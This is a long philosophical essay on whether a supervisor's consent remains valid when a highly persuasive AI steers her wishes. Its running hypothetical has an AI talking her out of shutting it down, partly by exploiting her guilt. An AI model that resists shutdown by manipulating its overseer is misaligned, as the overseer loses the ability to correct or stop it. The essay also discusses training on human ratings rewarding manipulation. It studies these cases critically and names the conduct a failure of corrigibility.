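# Consent and resistance when a far more persuasive AI steers what people want

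## The question and the terms it needs

AI persuasion is the use of text, speech or images produced by artificial intelligence to change what people believe, want or do. Most research on it concerns beliefs, such as whether a chatbot can shift someone's view of a policy or talk them out of a conspiracy theory. A system that persuaded far better than any human might also change what people want. That would matter for consent, by which people decide what others may do to them, and for preference-satisfying design, the attempt to build AI systems whose aim is to fulfil the preferences people state or reveal. Steering means any influence, legitimate or not, aimed at a particular change in what someone wants or decides.

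Suppose a supervisor who means to shut an AI system down first talks to it for an hour. It makes no threats and tells her nothing false, and she comes away sincerely wanting it to keep running. She can still reach the off switch. If a colleague asks, she explains her change of mind fluently and approves of it. We can't tell from her sincerity and the absence of lies how the AI persuaded her. It may have pointed out that a hospital relies on it overnight, or it may have worked out from months of her messages that she feels guilty about letting people down, and played on that guilt.

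Could the supervisor have resisted? Does her new wish count as consent to the system's staying on? And what should an AI built to follow her wishes do when her wishes before and after the conversation are opposite? The first question is psychological, and experiments can bear on it. The second is a moral question that experiments can't settle by themselves. The third draws on both and raises the further question of whether the AI should have held such a conversation at all. AI safety researchers use the word corrigibility for an AI's disposition to let its overseers correct it or shut it down, without blocking them or talking them out of it. An AI that disables the switch lacks that disposition, and so does one that leaves the switch alone but sets out to change the supervisor's mind about pressing it.

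### Consent and autonomy

Valid consent is agreement that makes permissible what would otherwise wrong the person who agrees. In *Consent and the Formation of Preferences* (2026), on the Blog of the APA, the philosopher Richard Pettigrew describes a guest who admires an ornament on a friend's bookshelf, is offered it as a gift, and takes it home. The guest seems to do nothing wrong, although taking the ornament without permission would have been theft. The bioethicists DeGrazia and Millum note in *Autonomy* (2021) that a surgeon who operates on a competent patient without permission commits assault. With the patient's valid consent, the same operation is permissible medical treatment.

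DeGrazia and Millum give five conditions for valid consent. The person consenting must be capable of deliberating about this particular choice. The person asking must disclose what she knows, has reason to think relevant and would reasonably be expected to mention. The person consenting must also understand what he is agreeing to, agree voluntarily (on purpose, and free of another party's illegitimate control), and give some recognised sign, such as a signature or a nod. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* gives a shorter formula, in which valid consent is capacitated, informed and voluntary. Consent can be valid even when the choice is bad. Someone can validly consent to a lip piercing and regret it, and the supervisor may be validly consenting even if she is making a mistake about the AI. She may also be right to leave it on even if she hasn't validly consented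 to it.

Medical consent fits the supervisor's case only in part. A patient waives a right over his own body, whereas the supervisor exercises authority over a machine on behalf of her employer and perhaps the public. If her agreement is defective, the people she acts for also have a complaint.

Autonomy is governing oneself by desires and values that are, in the relevant sense, one's own. On DeGrazia and Millum's account, for example, a woman lends money autonomously if she intends a loan rather than a gift, understands that the borrower will owe her, acts under no threat or irresistible compulsion, and could have refused if her own values had weighed against the loan. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two sides of autonomy. Agency is the freedom and ability to act on one's choices, and authenticity is having values and motives that are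 one's own and do not result from manipulation or deception. The supervisor keeps her agency because the switch still works, but her authenticity is in doubt.

Pettigrew returns to the ornament and supposes that the friend offers it because her family punished her whenever she wanted anything for herself. She now truly prefers that others have what they want, and on reflection she endorses that preference. Philosophers call this an adaptive preference, one formed by adjusting to pressure or limited options. Pettigrew still finds something wrong in taking the ornament, though less than if she had never offered it, and much less than if the guest had threatened her. If Pettigrew is right about this case, how someone came to want something can weaken their consent, even when the want is genuine and harmless.

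### Coercion, persuasion and manipulation

A robber who says "Your money or your life!" coerces her victim by taking away an option he was entitled to, which is keeping both. A surgeon who honestly tells a patient that he will die without an operation presents a similar-sounding choice but does not coerce him. DeGrazia and Millum explain the difference using a moral baseline. A threat is a proposal to leave someone worse off than he should be, and the surgeon is not responsible for the disease.

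They also observe that the kind of influence and its strength vary independently. Most people would laugh off a threat to spill water on their shoes, but it is still a threat. A reasonable parent may find it impossible to refuse an offer to pay for a child's otherwise unaffordable chemotherapy, yet offers do not typically violate anyone's rights. So finding out how many people can resist a certain AI would not show whether the agreement of those who gave way is valid.

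Rational persuasion means influencing someone with relevant facts and sound reasoning that they can inspect and reject. In DeGrazia and Millum's example, a patient is considering surgery for back pain. His doctor sets out the evidence for surgery and for physiotherapy, lists the side effects, and reminds him that his pain comes and goes and will probably ease within weeks. He decides against the operation, as she thinks he should, and few people would object to her steering him this way.

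Manipulation is steering someone by trickery, pressure or interference with their response to reasons. For example, a doctor hears that a patient wants to move to a different practice. She tells him how bad she feels that he is leaving, and he stays out of guilt, though she has neither threatened him nor lied to him. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) lists more of these everyday tactics, including charm, nagging, peer pressure and making someone doubt their own judgement. It distinguishes them from global manipulation, an imagined case in which someone reprograms all or most of a person's mental states, including their values. Philosophers hold several rival theories of what the everyday tactics have in common.

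Bengio and colleagues describe manipulation as influencing someone to achieve a goal without that person's full awareness or understanding, and rational persuasion as influencing someone through honest and rational arguments so that he authentically endorses his new beliefs. They add that researchers disagree about how to identify harmful manipulation in practice and separate it from legitimate influence. For example, the patient who stays out of guilt may know exactly what his doctor is doing, so a test of awareness could fail to count her influence as manipulation. The supervisor does endorse her new wish, so a test of endorsement depends on whether she endorses it authentically.

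Real conversations also mix rational persuasion with manipulation. El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, define manipulative AI output as output that exploits cognitive biases or misrepresents information in ways likely to degrade a person's decision-making. They concede that the two are hard to separate. A fitness coach may cite good evidence on the health benefits of exercise and shame a client about his body in the same session. If the client then trains more, it may be impossible to say which remark caused the change. An hour's conversation with an AI could easily contain both kinds of influence.

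### Why a changed want is hard to notice

The supervisor could check a lie about facts. If the AI had told her that last night's error log was empty, she could have opened the log. But she has no such record of what she wants. She can only ask herself whether she wants the system to keep running, and she answers using the preferences that the conversation changed. She finds that she does want it, and the want feels like her own. The patient who decided against back surgery also feels that his decision is his own, and he has good reason to. People feel this as readily after skilled manipulation as after good advice, so the feeling is poor evidence of either.

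She could still compare the new want with the old one if she remembered the old one accurately, but people are bad at remembering their old beliefs. In *Poor metacognitive awareness of belief change*, Wolfe and Williams (2018) asked people how effective they thought spanking was as discipline, and in a later session gave them a one-sided text that agreed or disagreed with their view. The participants then reported their current belief and tried to recall their original one. Their recollections leaned towards their current beliefs, so people whose minds had changed would tend to underestimate the change. Wolfe and Williams did not test memory for old wants, but it is plausibly just as unreliable.

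Something similar happens with AI writing tools. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* reports two experiments in which 2,582 participants wrote about contested social questions while an assistant suggested slanted ways to finish their sentences. The participants' attitudes shifted towards the slant. Mor Naaman, an information scientist at Cornell University, told Science News, in *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, that few people realise chatbots are pushing them to think a certain way. It may matter that the opinion appeared within text the participants were writing themselves.

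People usually notice some kinds of steering, such as nagging and guilt trips, while they are happening, and may resent them. The difficulty is with steering that people don't resent afterwards.

### Reward functions and training on human ratings

Researchers represent what a person wants with a reward function, which is a rule that scores outcomes. In the supervisor's case there are two outcomes: the AI is off or it is running. Before the conversation, her reward function gives 1 to "off" and 0 to "running". Afterwards the scores are reversed. Suppose the AI's task is to fulfil whatever wishes she has at the end of the day. It scores 1 if it keeps quiet and lets her shut it down, but it also scores 1 if it persuades her to leave it running. The score doesn't distinguish doing what she wanted from changing what she wanted. A designer who cares about the difference has to decide which of her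 two reward functions counts, or restrict how the AI may change what she wants.

Developers also use reward functions to train AI systems, in a method called reinforcement learning. The model produces an output, the reward function scores it, and an algorithm adjusts the model's internal settings to make outputs like the high-scoring ones more likely and those like the low-scoring ones less likely. After many rounds, the model tends to produce whatever earned high scores, which may differ from what the developer intended.

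A language model, such as the one behind a chatbot, first learns patterns from an enormous amount of text. Developers then refine it, often through reinforcement learning from human feedback. People rate the model's answers or pick the better of two, and their judgements are used to score its answers. Usually a second model learns to predict these judgements, because people couldn't read every answer that training requires. For mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the result, developers can instead use what Bengio and colleagues call verifiable rewards.

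A wrong sum is marked wrong however charming the answer is, but a person who rates an answer may score it higher because it pleased or swayed her. Bengio and colleagues therefore warn that training on human feedback may reward models for manipulating users. This could happen even if the model had no wish for approval, as long as manipulative answers scored better on average than honest ones.

### How strong a persuader?

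Arguments about superpersuasion, meaning persuasive ability well beyond that of the best humans, often mix claims of very different strength. The weakest claim is that AI persuades better than human experts such as professional campaigners or negotiators. This comparison implies little about how often people are persuaded. If the best human canvasser won over three people in a hundred and an AI won over six, the AI would be twice as persuasive, but 94 people would remain unpersuaded.

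A much stronger claim is that AI can move most people on most matters. This claim needs to specify how far people move and how long the AI has to move them, because a shift of a few points on a survey scale is much smaller than giving up a settled commitment. The strongest claim is that AI can make anyone want anything, which would be refuted by one person who held out on one matter.

In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues reported that AI systems in experiments were often at least as persuasive as non-expert humans and could match experts at writing static text, but that there was still little evidence from real-world settings. These findings help compare AI with experts, but they don't settle the stronger claims about AI persuasion.

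These differences affect how the supervisor's employer can protect itself. If AI is only more persuasive than the experts, the company might choose a stubborn supervisor or require a second person to approve any decision to leave the system on. If AI can move most people on most matters, a second person who also talks to the system is weak protection. If it can make anyone want anything, choosing a different person doesn't help, and the company would have to prevent the conversation.

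## Whether a desire someone else implanted can be your own

People usually refuse something because it conflicts with what they value. A persuader that could make anyone want anything could change what they value, and this suggests an argument that the people it steers are unable to refuse:

1. To reject an outcome, a person must judge it by values she holds.
2. Successful steering replaces those values with values that favour the outcome.
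3. So a successfully steered person has no standpoint left from which to reject the outcome.

Step 1 of this no-standpoint argument is hard to deny. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* (2002) compares governing oneself with governing a country. When an army dictates to a president which laws to approve, the president has a point of view separate from the generals', so the army has someone to bully. A single person has no second point of view that is independent in this way. The supervisor may still turn against her new wish to keep the AI running. She may find evidence in an error log against something she came to believe, a colleague she trusts may disagree, or she may hate the idea that a machine talked her round. In each case she relies on a value she still holds, such as accuracy, trust or independence, so Step 1 stands. But a manipulator who wanted to rule out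 every objection would have to change all of these values too.

Step 2 is true of the cases that philosophers imagine. *Manipulation Cases in Free Will and Moral Responsibility, Part 1* (De Marco and Cyr, 2024) reproduces one by the philosopher Alfred Mele. Sally goes to bed one of the kindest people alive. Overnight, psychologists erase her competing values and implant those of Chuck, who enjoys killing people, but leave her memory alone. She wakes up wanting to kill a neighbour. The desire surprises her, because she remembers what she was like. She thinks it over, sees that it fits her new values, finds no good reason to hold back, and kills him. Sally can tell that she has changed, but she has no value left that counts against the change. The supervisor is better placed, because an hour's conversation altered what she wants for one machine, and she probably cares as much as before about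 honesty and her employer.

The conclusion therefore follows for Sally, but whether her desire to kill is her own is a separate question. In *Beyond History*, Weimer (2009) discusses Martin Luther, who supposedly said he could do nothing but stand by his beliefs, and a devoted father who couldn't stop caring about his children if he tried. Neither man thinks he should give up these values, and neither could, yet few people would deny that the values are theirs. If an implanted desire is foreign, it must be for some reason other than the person's inability to give it up. Philosophers disagree about whether to look for that reason in the person's present mind or in her past.

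### Wanting to be moved by a desire

In 1971 the philosopher Harry Frankfurt argued that freedom of the will depends on a person's attitude to her own desires. A first-order desire is a desire to do something, such as take a drug. A second-order volition is a desire for a particular first-order desire to be the one that moves you to act. Frankfurt's unwilling addict craves the drug but wishes the craving did not move him. According to a Pomona College commentary on Frankfurt's paper, he is not free because his will is not the one he wants to have. On accounts like Frankfurt's, an addict who has no objection to his craving can be autonomous even if he could not resist the drug.

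The supervisor passes Frankfurt's test because she wants to leave the AI running and is content to let that desire guide her. If the AI had implanted only the desire to leave it running, she might have wished that guilt did not move her so easily, and she would have failed. The test therefore misses manipulation thorough enough to change both what she wants and how she feels about wanting it.

The standard objection to Frankfurt's account is that a manipulator who can install a first-order desire can also install a matching second-order volition, which gives the victim exactly the mental structure Frankfurt requires. Taylor Cyr gives the example of someone who commits a terrible act after recent brainwashing convinced him that it was the best thing to do. Adding a third level of desire does not help, since the manipulator can install that too. Critics had also asked what makes the second-order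 volition one's own, and if the answer is always a higher desire, the series never ends. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on autonomy, Frankfurt replied that the series can end in a commitment the person makes without reservation, but Sally has no reservations, so she meets that condition too.

Frankfurt accepted this consequence. In a passage quoted by Mele (2025), in *Moral Responsibility*, he wrote that if someone is wholeheartedly behind a desire, and it fits well with the rest of his mind, then for the purposes of moral responsibility "it really does not matter how he got that way". This is less strange than it sounds, because nobody chooses the upbringing that gave them their first values, and if people could own only values they had chosen from scratch, they would own none. But it means Frankfurt can't deny that Sally's desire is her own just because psychologists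 implanted it overnight.

### Desires with a past

Gerald Dworkin, who developed a similar two-level account in the 1970s, added a condition he called procedural independence. A person's endorsement of a desire counts only if she reached it free of influences, such as hypnosis or deception, that subvert her ability to reflect. This rules out an endorsement that a manipulator installs along with the desire. But teachers and friends also influence how people reflect, and the condition leaves open the hard question of which influences subvert reflection and which improve it. The AI improved the supervisor's reflection if it reminded her about a hospital she had forgotten, but probably subverted it if it played on her guilt until she could think of little else.

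John Christman made the person's own reaction the test. Mele (1993), in *History and Personal Autonomy*, quotes the version of 1991, which has three conditions:

- The person did not resist the desire as it developed, or would not have resisted had she paid attention to the process.
- Her lack of resistance was not due to factors that inhibit self-reflection.
- The reflection involved is minimally rational and free of self-deception.

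Christman later revised the test so that, as Weimer describes it, a desire is autonomous only if the person would not feel alienated from it after sustained critical reflection on how she came to have it.

Suppose someone shows the supervisor how the AI chose its words. If it relied on the hospital's need for the machine, she probably won't mind. If it spent the hour playing on her guilt, she may feel used and find that the desire is gone. Christman's revised test can therefore distinguish two conversations that felt the same to her. Its answer is less clear if she resents the method but still endorses the result, as people sometimes do with a strict education.

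Mele's best-known example is harder for the test. *The Threat from Manipulation Arguments* (Matheson, 2018) quotes a version in which Ann is a philosopher devoted to her work. Her colleague Beth is as talented but enjoys other pursuits more and works only as much as she must. Their dean wants more work from Beth, so he has psychologists identify the values that drive Ann, and neuroscientists implant them in Beth and remove whatever competes with them. Beth now works as hard as Ann, and on reflection both women fully support their way of life. Most people feel that Ann's devotion is her own but that Beth's, at least at first, is not.

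Frankfurt's test can't distinguish the two women, because their minds now have the same relevant structure. Weimer suspects that Christman's revised test will have trouble too, since how a person reacts to her history depends on the mind she has now. If Beth learned of the dean's scheme, she might be grateful for it, because she now thinks work matters more than anything and the scheme got her working.

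Under Mele's own condition, as Weimer sets it out, a value is not authentically Beth's if she acquired it in a way that bypassed her capacities for control over her mental life, such as the ability to assess and revise her values, and as a result she is practically unable to shed it. This condition does not depend on what Beth would think. Mele makes an exception if she arranged the bypassing herself, or if she has or had other values, not themselves implanted in this way, that would support her identifying with the new one.

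The supervisor's conversation is hard to fit into this scheme, because neuroscientists operate on a brain and the AI only talked. She had to understand its sentences and weigh them, so it bypassed her capacities only partly, if at all. She could probably also drop the want within a week. And if she already cared about hospital patients, a value of her own supports the new want. On Mele's condition, then, the want is probably hers, even if the AI chose its words cynically.

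In 2025 Mele defends a still narrower principle, about moral responsibility. A person is not responsible for an action if four conditions hold. First, for years his values ruled out even a desire to do such a thing. Second, he was responsible for having those values. Third, recent manipulation that he did not consent to suddenly and radically changed them, so that the action now attracts him. Fourth, given his new values, he either cannot do otherwise or can do so only because of other implanted values that are radically unlike his old ones. Sally's case fits if she had made herself kind by her own efforts. The supervisor's case does not fit, because her old values never ruled out wanting to leave a machine on. The principle therefore gives no reason to excuse her, though it doesn't show that she is responsible.

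Acquiring a desire autonomously may not be enough to make it your own either. Mele describes Alice, an addiction specialist who decides after careful thought to make herself a heroin addict to study the experience. Later she judges the experiment too dangerous and finds she can't stop. She no longer has the desire autonomously, even though she developed it that way. Weimer adds a second addict, who could quit if she decided to, but whose addiction keeps her from ever thinking rationally about quitting. He concludes that to hold a value autonomously, a person must be able to recognise when changed circumstances call for giving it up, and to act on that judgement. Even Luther's steadfastness would look less autonomous if he had been unable to consider good evidence that his favourite passages of scripture were forgeries.

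Weimer's condition is the easiest to check. A colleague could tell the supervisor that the hospital has moved to another system and see whether she reconsiders. If she can't take in the news, she has lost control of the desire, no matter how she acquired it.

### Pereboom's four cases

The tests that depend on history presuppose that a manipulated past differs in some important way from an ordinary one. Derk Pereboom tries to show with his four-case argument that it does not. The argument concerns moral responsibility, in the sense of deserving praise or blame, and determinism, the thesis that the past and the laws of nature together fix everything that happens. Compatibilists think people can be responsible for their actions even if determinism is true, and incompatibilists disagree.

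In all four cases Professor Plum kills Ms White for selfish reasons and meets the conditions that leading compatibilists have proposed. He acts in character and on a desire that he endorses. His deliberation responds to reasons, and he can regulate his behaviour in light of moral reasons.

In Case 1, neuroscientists manipulate Plum's brain directly. In Pereboom's original version, they use a radio-like device to produce his every mental state from moment to moment, and critics objected that such a Plum is hardly an agent. In a later version, they press a button just before he starts to deliberate, which makes his reasoning more selfish than it would have been and ensures that he decides to kill. Most people judge that he is not responsible.

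In Case 2, neuroscientists created Plum but cannot control him directly. They programmed him to weigh reasons in a way that is often, but not always, selfish, and in the circumstances this leads him to kill. Pereboom argues that it can't matter whether the scientists intervene seconds or decades before the killing.

Case 3 involves no scientists; instead, Plum's family and community rigorously trained him in the same selfish habits when he was too young to prevent it. The causes are more familiar than a team of neuroscientists, but Pereboom sees no other relevant difference.

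In Case 4, Plum has a normal upbringing in a world where determinism is true. He turns out just as selfish and kills Ms White. If he is not responsible in Case 1, and no difference between one case and the next changes that, he is not responsible in Case 4 either. According to Pereboom, this is because factors beyond Plum's control determine his decision in every case.

If he is right, and determinism is true, the supervisor who gave in to the AI and a supervisor who reached the same decision alone are equally unfree in this sense. So lack of free will could not explain why the AI's influence is worse than a friend's advice. But this does not show that the idea of manipulation itself rests on mistaken intuitions about free will, because even someone who thinks nobody deserves blame can distinguish surgery with permission from surgery without it.

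### Replies to the four cases

A hard-line reply denies that the manipulated Plum is unfree. Michael McKenna defends one in *Resisting the Manipulation Argument* by taking the cases in reverse order. He starts with the ordinary Plum of Case 4, who can feel remorse or pride, resents injuries, and grew up as other people do. A fair-minded person who is undecided about determinism should leave open whether this Plum is responsible. Pereboom himself insists that no step between the cases makes a difference, so the question should remain open all the way back to Case 1. McKenna concludes only that it isn't clear that Plum lacks responsibility there.

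Pereboom answers that someone undecided about Case 4 should be open to new considerations, and may find the button in Case 1 a clearer case and learn from it. McKenna grants that Case 1 carries some weight but denies that it is decisive, because other examples support the opposite view. Religious conversion or the birth of a child can transform people's values in ways they don't control, and we still hold them responsible. McKenna describes a woman who as a child watched a parent die slowly through early, brutal chemotherapy. She grew up determined not to waste her life, and she regards that history as a source of her autonomy. Pereboom must deny that she is free and responsible in the relevant sense, and he concedes that this counts against his view.

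McKenna admits that nobody set out to shape this woman. The AI, however, was trying to change the supervisor's mind. That difference may matter less than it seems. De Marco and Cyr describe Natalie, who was as sweet as Sally until an electromagnetic storm altered her brain overnight and she killed her neighbour. Many people would excuse her too, though nobody manipulated her. Matheson uses cases like this to argue against the proposal that people lose responsibility when another agent covertly controls them. If he is right, we can ask whether an AI's influence has made a desire less a person's own without first settling whether the AI has real intentions. Its intentions, or its developer's, could still affect whether anyone wronged that person.

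Responsibility is also different from autonomy. De Marco and Cyr report John Martin Fischer's suggestion that manipulated agents make us uneasy because they have lost autonomy, and that people can be responsible without being autonomous. On that view, we might rightly blame the supervisor for leaving a dangerous system on and still deny that her decision was autonomous. A hard-line reply that showed manipulated people can be blameworthy would therefore not automatically show that their consent is valid.

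Soft-line replies concede that Plum is not responsible in Case 1 and deny that Case 4 is relevantly similar. Some find the difference in Plum's relation to the manipulator, others in the way the manipulator bypassed his capacities. The main worry about such replies is that an opponent can redesign the case. Mele imagines a goddess, Diana, who assembles a fertilised egg so that the resulting man, Ernie, will perform a certain act thirty years later. She bypasses none of his capacities, because he does not have any yet.

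Buckareff (2025), in *Direct Manipulation Undermines Intentional Agency (Not Just Free Agency)*, offers a soft-line reply to Case 1 alone, arguing that Plum does not make a decision there at all. He compares the case to one in which a neurophysiologist reads a man's intentions from his brain and then produces the matching movements. The man's arm goes where he meant it to, but only because a second agent chose to move it, so the movement is not his own intentional action. For Buckareff, an exercise of agency must begin with the person's own intention and remain under his guidance until he carries it out. Plum does form an intention to make up his mind about Ms White, but the scientists then guide the process to the answer they want, so the second requirement fails. The argument does not depend on determinism, since the result would be the same if the button only made the murder more likely.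 A computer doing the scientists' job would undermine Plum's agency just as much, but a brain implant that only helped him reach his own decisions would not.

Pereboom had pointed out that ordinary news, such as a team's loss, can also make people more selfish for a while. Buckareff replies that the disappointed fan is responding to his surroundings, and nobody is guiding his deliberation towards a chosen result. The supervisor falls between the fan and Plum. She was responding to sentences, as the fan responds to a score, but the AI selected those sentences to produce a particular decision. If the AI often failed to persuade people, her position would be much closer to the fan's. If it could foresee each of her replies and had an effective answer ready, it would be more like the scientists, although it would still be working through her understanding. Buckareff, who also finds McKenna's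 approach attractive, does not extend his argument to Cases 2 and 3, so even if he is right about Case 1, Pereboom could begin again from Case 2.

### When the AI also steers the reflection

Suppose the conversation continues for a second hour, and the AI persuades the supervisor that only insecure people revisit their decisions and that resenting influence is childish. When a colleague later shows her how the AI used her guilt, she replies that it understood her very well.

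The supervisor passes Frankfurt's test more easily than before. She also passes Christman's revised test, because she reflects on the history of her desire and feels no alienation from it. But the AI supplied the standards she reflects with. Weimer notes that a mind-controller need not destroy his victim's capacity for reflection. He can make the implanted values so central to her that she judges the rest of her life by them and seldom judges the values themselves. Christman's 1991 version might disqualify the supervisor's desire, since it excludes influences that inhibit self-reflection. But she is still reflecting, perhaps at length, and one could argue that the AI redirected her reflection without inhibiting it.

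Procedural independence gives a firmer answer, because Dworkin meant it to exclude interference with reflection. Mele's condition also counts against the want being her own if the AI bypassed her capacities and she now can't shed it. Neither verdict depends on her opinion, which is a strength here, but it also means she is badly placed to reach the verdict herself. Someone else would have to, using the transcript and some knowledge of what she was like before.

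The other accounts are less helpful. On Pereboom's account, the second hour makes no difference, because in a deterministic world she already lacked the relevant freedom. McKenna could still treat her freedom as an open question, provided she met the compatibilist conditions. On Buckareff's view, the answer would depend on whether she or the AI was now guiding her deliberation.

### Global manipulation and partial steering

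Sally and Beth are victims of something close to global manipulation, the wholesale reprogramming of a person. The AI only partly steered the supervisor in the first hour. Unlike Sally, she kept other values that could support an objection. If she learns that the AI exploited her guilt, she can object because she dislikes being manipulated, or because her employer trusted her to judge the matter coolly. She may not object unprompted, since the new want feels like any other.

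Evidence from cults suggests that real attempts to remake people succeed less completely than those in the philosophers' cases. *Unlearning Agency* (Metz, 2025) draws on research that describes brainwashing as slow, messy and resistible. It appears to work better at keeping long-standing members than at creating instant converts. Its effects can still be extreme. In the mid-1990s, several men in the Heaven's Gate cult had themselves castrated, and were so eager that they tossed a coin to decide who would go first. A psychiatrist who examined one member seeking the operation found no psychotic symptoms, and the clinical impression was that his wish was authentic and long-standing.

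Metz argues that such members have learned to stop seeing themselves as people who can make their own decisions. They adopt the group's preferences and also come to prefer having no separate ones in future. Because the group often punishes independent thought, they come to distrust their own judgement. A member may keep many of his old beliefs and tastes but not regard them as grounds for objecting to anything. So whether someone can still refuse depends less on how many of his values survive steering than on whether he still trusts himself to use them.

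Repeated partial steering could also add up. If the supervisor talks to the AI every day for a year, she can judge each conversation by the values she still has, which gives her far more chances to object than Sally had. But an early conversation might weaken the value that would have made her object to a later one. Her values could end up very different without any single change being big enough to alarm her.

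The no-standpoint argument therefore succeeds in cases of global manipulation, and nearly succeeds where steering destroys a person's trust in her own judgement. It fails at Step 2 for the supervisor after the first hour, because the AI replaced too little. Even where the argument succeeds, it shows only that the person can't reject the outcome. To show that her desire is not her own, one also has to show that something was wrong with how she came by it, or that she can no longer reconsider it when she has good reason to.

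## When agreement won by steering counts as consent

A person's agreement can be invalid even when the want behind it is her own. A patient's wish to be free of back pain is his own, but if the surgeon hid the risks of the operation, the patient's signature does not authorize it. So even if the supervisor's wish to keep the AI running is her own, her agreement may be invalid because of how the AI won it.

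Medical ethicists widely hold that manipulation undermines consent. Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King gave an influential account of manipulation in *A History and Theory of Informed Consent* (1986). In one of their examples, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a doctor makes clear that she will be upset if a patient doesn't take a drug. He isn't convinced that the drug is best for him, but he agrees because he is intimidated and wants to stay on good terms with her. Refusing would have been awkward, though not overwhelmingly difficult. Faden, Beauchamp and King call such cases manipulation, which they place between rational persuasion and coercion.

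Other cases are harder to classify. *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?* (Gorin 2014) describes a doctor who thinks an expensive treatment would be wasted on his ninety-year-old patient. She insists on having it. He could tell her that 90 per cent of patients survive the treatment, but he tells her that 10 per cent do not, and she decides against it, as he intended. Both statements are true and report the same fact. Every doctor has to choose some wording, but that doesn't by itself justify choosing it to change her mind, just as a passenger who can't avoid bumping into people on a crowded train isn't entitled to bump a rival for a job out of the door as it closes. To say whether the patient's refusal is valid, we need to know what manipulation is and whether it always spoils consent.

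### An AI that steers openly and tells the truth

Suppose the AI tells the supervisor that it wants to change her mind about shutting it down, and then says only true things. It describes the hospital's needs but keeps mentioning one tired nurse, because it knows the supervisor hates letting people down.

Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence, which the target is unaware of and could not easily discover. The supervisor knows what the AI wants but not why it keeps mentioning the nurse, so part of the influence is hidden. If the AI explained that too, it would no longer be manipulating her under this definition. But the definition leaves out guilt trips and nagging, which people usually notice. Some philosophers reply that the manipulator only has to hide his intention, but a teenager who nags for a new phone hides neither his method nor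 his aim.

Trickery accounts handle the nurse example better. On these accounts, a manipulator gets someone to adopt a faulty mental state, which may be a false belief, an emotion out of proportion to its object, or attention fixed on something that matters little. A manipulator can do this with true sentences. If the supervisor thinks so much about the nurse that she forgets a serious security report, her attention is faulty even though every sentence was accurate. Trickery accounts have difficulty with pressure, because a father who buys the phone to get some peace may have no false beliefs or misplaced emotions.

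Robert Noggle, who wrote the Encyclopedia's entry on manipulation, tries to cover both kinds of case with his mistake account. He proposes that manipulation works by inducing a mistake. Trickery induces a faulty mental state, and pressure induces akrasia, acting against one's own better judgement. This account fits a father who gives in though he thinks he should refuse, but not one who judges, perhaps correctly, that an evening's quiet is worth the price of a phone.

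One could instead treat manipulation as pressure that falls short of coercion, as Faden, Beauchamp and King's example suggests. The AI would exert pressure if it hinted that it would be less helpful in future or refused to drop the subject. If it only talks about the nurse, it may exert none. But a conjuror's misdirection exerts no pressure either, and most philosophers who discuss manipulative pressure say only that some manipulation works through pressure.

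Massimo Renzo defines manipulation as intentional interference with a person's efforts to respond to her reasons. The interference may lead her to do something she has no good reason to do, or to do the right thing for the wrong reason. So the AI could be manipulating the supervisor even if she ought to leave it on, provided it got her to do so out of guilt rather than concern for the patients. The account is hard to assess until we know which reasons count. In another of Gorin's cases, Jacques believes that life would be meaningless without God and that he would then have no reason to go on living. His cousin James, who stands to inherit, presents him with the best arguments for atheism. Jacques thinks them through, accepts them and takes his own life. He responds faultlessly to his reasons as he sees them. Renzo could say that James interfered only by appealing to reasons that Jacques does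 not recognise. Gorin concludes that a person can manipulate someone using nothing but good reasons or sound arguments.

Michael Klenk thinks manipulators have a careless attitude. They use a method without regard to whether it reveals any reason for the target to do as they wish. This description fits an AI that chooses sentences only because similar sentences have worked before, even if the AI is open and truthful. But such an AI might happen to give the supervisor only excellent reasons, and it would be odd to call that manipulation. It is also unclear whether software has attitudes at all. Graff (2025), in *The Right to One's Own Reasons*, argues that standard accounts presuppose a manipulative intention or attitude that we can't identify in many cases where algorithms choose what people see. Graff would ask whether the influence undermines people's capacity to act for good reasons, and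 whether the reasons they act on fit their wider commitments. Defenders of Klenk's approach could look for the carelessness in the developer.

Shlomo Cohen gives up on defining manipulation. He thinks an influence is more or less manipulative depending on how many features it shares with the clearest cases. These features include exploiting a person's psychological weaknesses, lacking transparency, and having effects she doesn't want. The AI that mentions the nurse is fairly transparent but exploits a weakness, so it falls somewhere in the middle. Cohen's category is very wide and includes soothing someone's insecurities so that a conversation goes smoothly. He also denies that manipulation is typically bad.

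If Cohen is right, consent isn't invalid just because it was won by manipulation. Gorin's view has a similar consequence. A surgeon who presents excellent evidence for an operation only because she wants the fee resembles James, yet her patient's consent looks valid. The more kinds of influence we count as manipulation, the less plausible it is that manipulation always invalidates consent. The philosopher Anne Barnhill suggests that for many practical purposes we should identify the feature of an influence that worries us and ask whether influence of that sort is objectionable.

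### True statements and missing ones

One such feature is omission. Suppose the AI doesn't mention that the hospital has a backup system. Breakey (2023), in *Is Rational Manipulation Permissible?*, imagines Anna and Bob discussing abortion. Anna is strongly pro-choice and knows some facts about fetal development that Bob would take as evidence against her view. She thinks he would be wrong to take them that way, so she doesn't mention them. Everything she tells him is true, and she sincerely believes her conclusion. Breakey calls this rational manipulation and argues that it disrespects Bob's consent to the discussion, because Bob presumably wants to decide on all the evidence he would find relevant. It also fails what Breakey calls a sunlight test, because it works only if Bob doesn't know about it.

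This charge wouldn't apply to Anna if Bob had a compelling reason to expect one-sided arguments, as a customer does with a salesman. So an AI that announces it will argue only its own side is no longer a rational manipulator in Breakey's sense. But the announcement may not be enough for valid consent, because DeGrazia and Millum's conditions require whoever asks for consent to disclose relevant facts, and the backup system is surely one. The announcement also doesn't cancel the effect of tone and repetition. *Situating Vulnerability* (2026), a proposal for governing AI systems that behave like people, describes influence through warmth, framing and the order of options, which users don't defend themselves against because they don't experience it as coercion. It concludes that apparent consent is no evidence of autonomy and that disclosure alone can't solve the problem.

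### Preferences shaped by injustice

A person's agreement may also be suspect because of influences that shaped her long before anyone asked for it. Enoch (2020), in *False Consciousness for Liberals, Part I*, argues that consent matters because autonomy is valuable, and he distinguishes two values that are both called autonomy. A person has sovereignty over a matter if she has the last word on it. She has nonalienation if her own deep commitments settle it. A wife who pours away her husband's whisky may bring his life closer to his deep commitments, but she violates his sovereignty.

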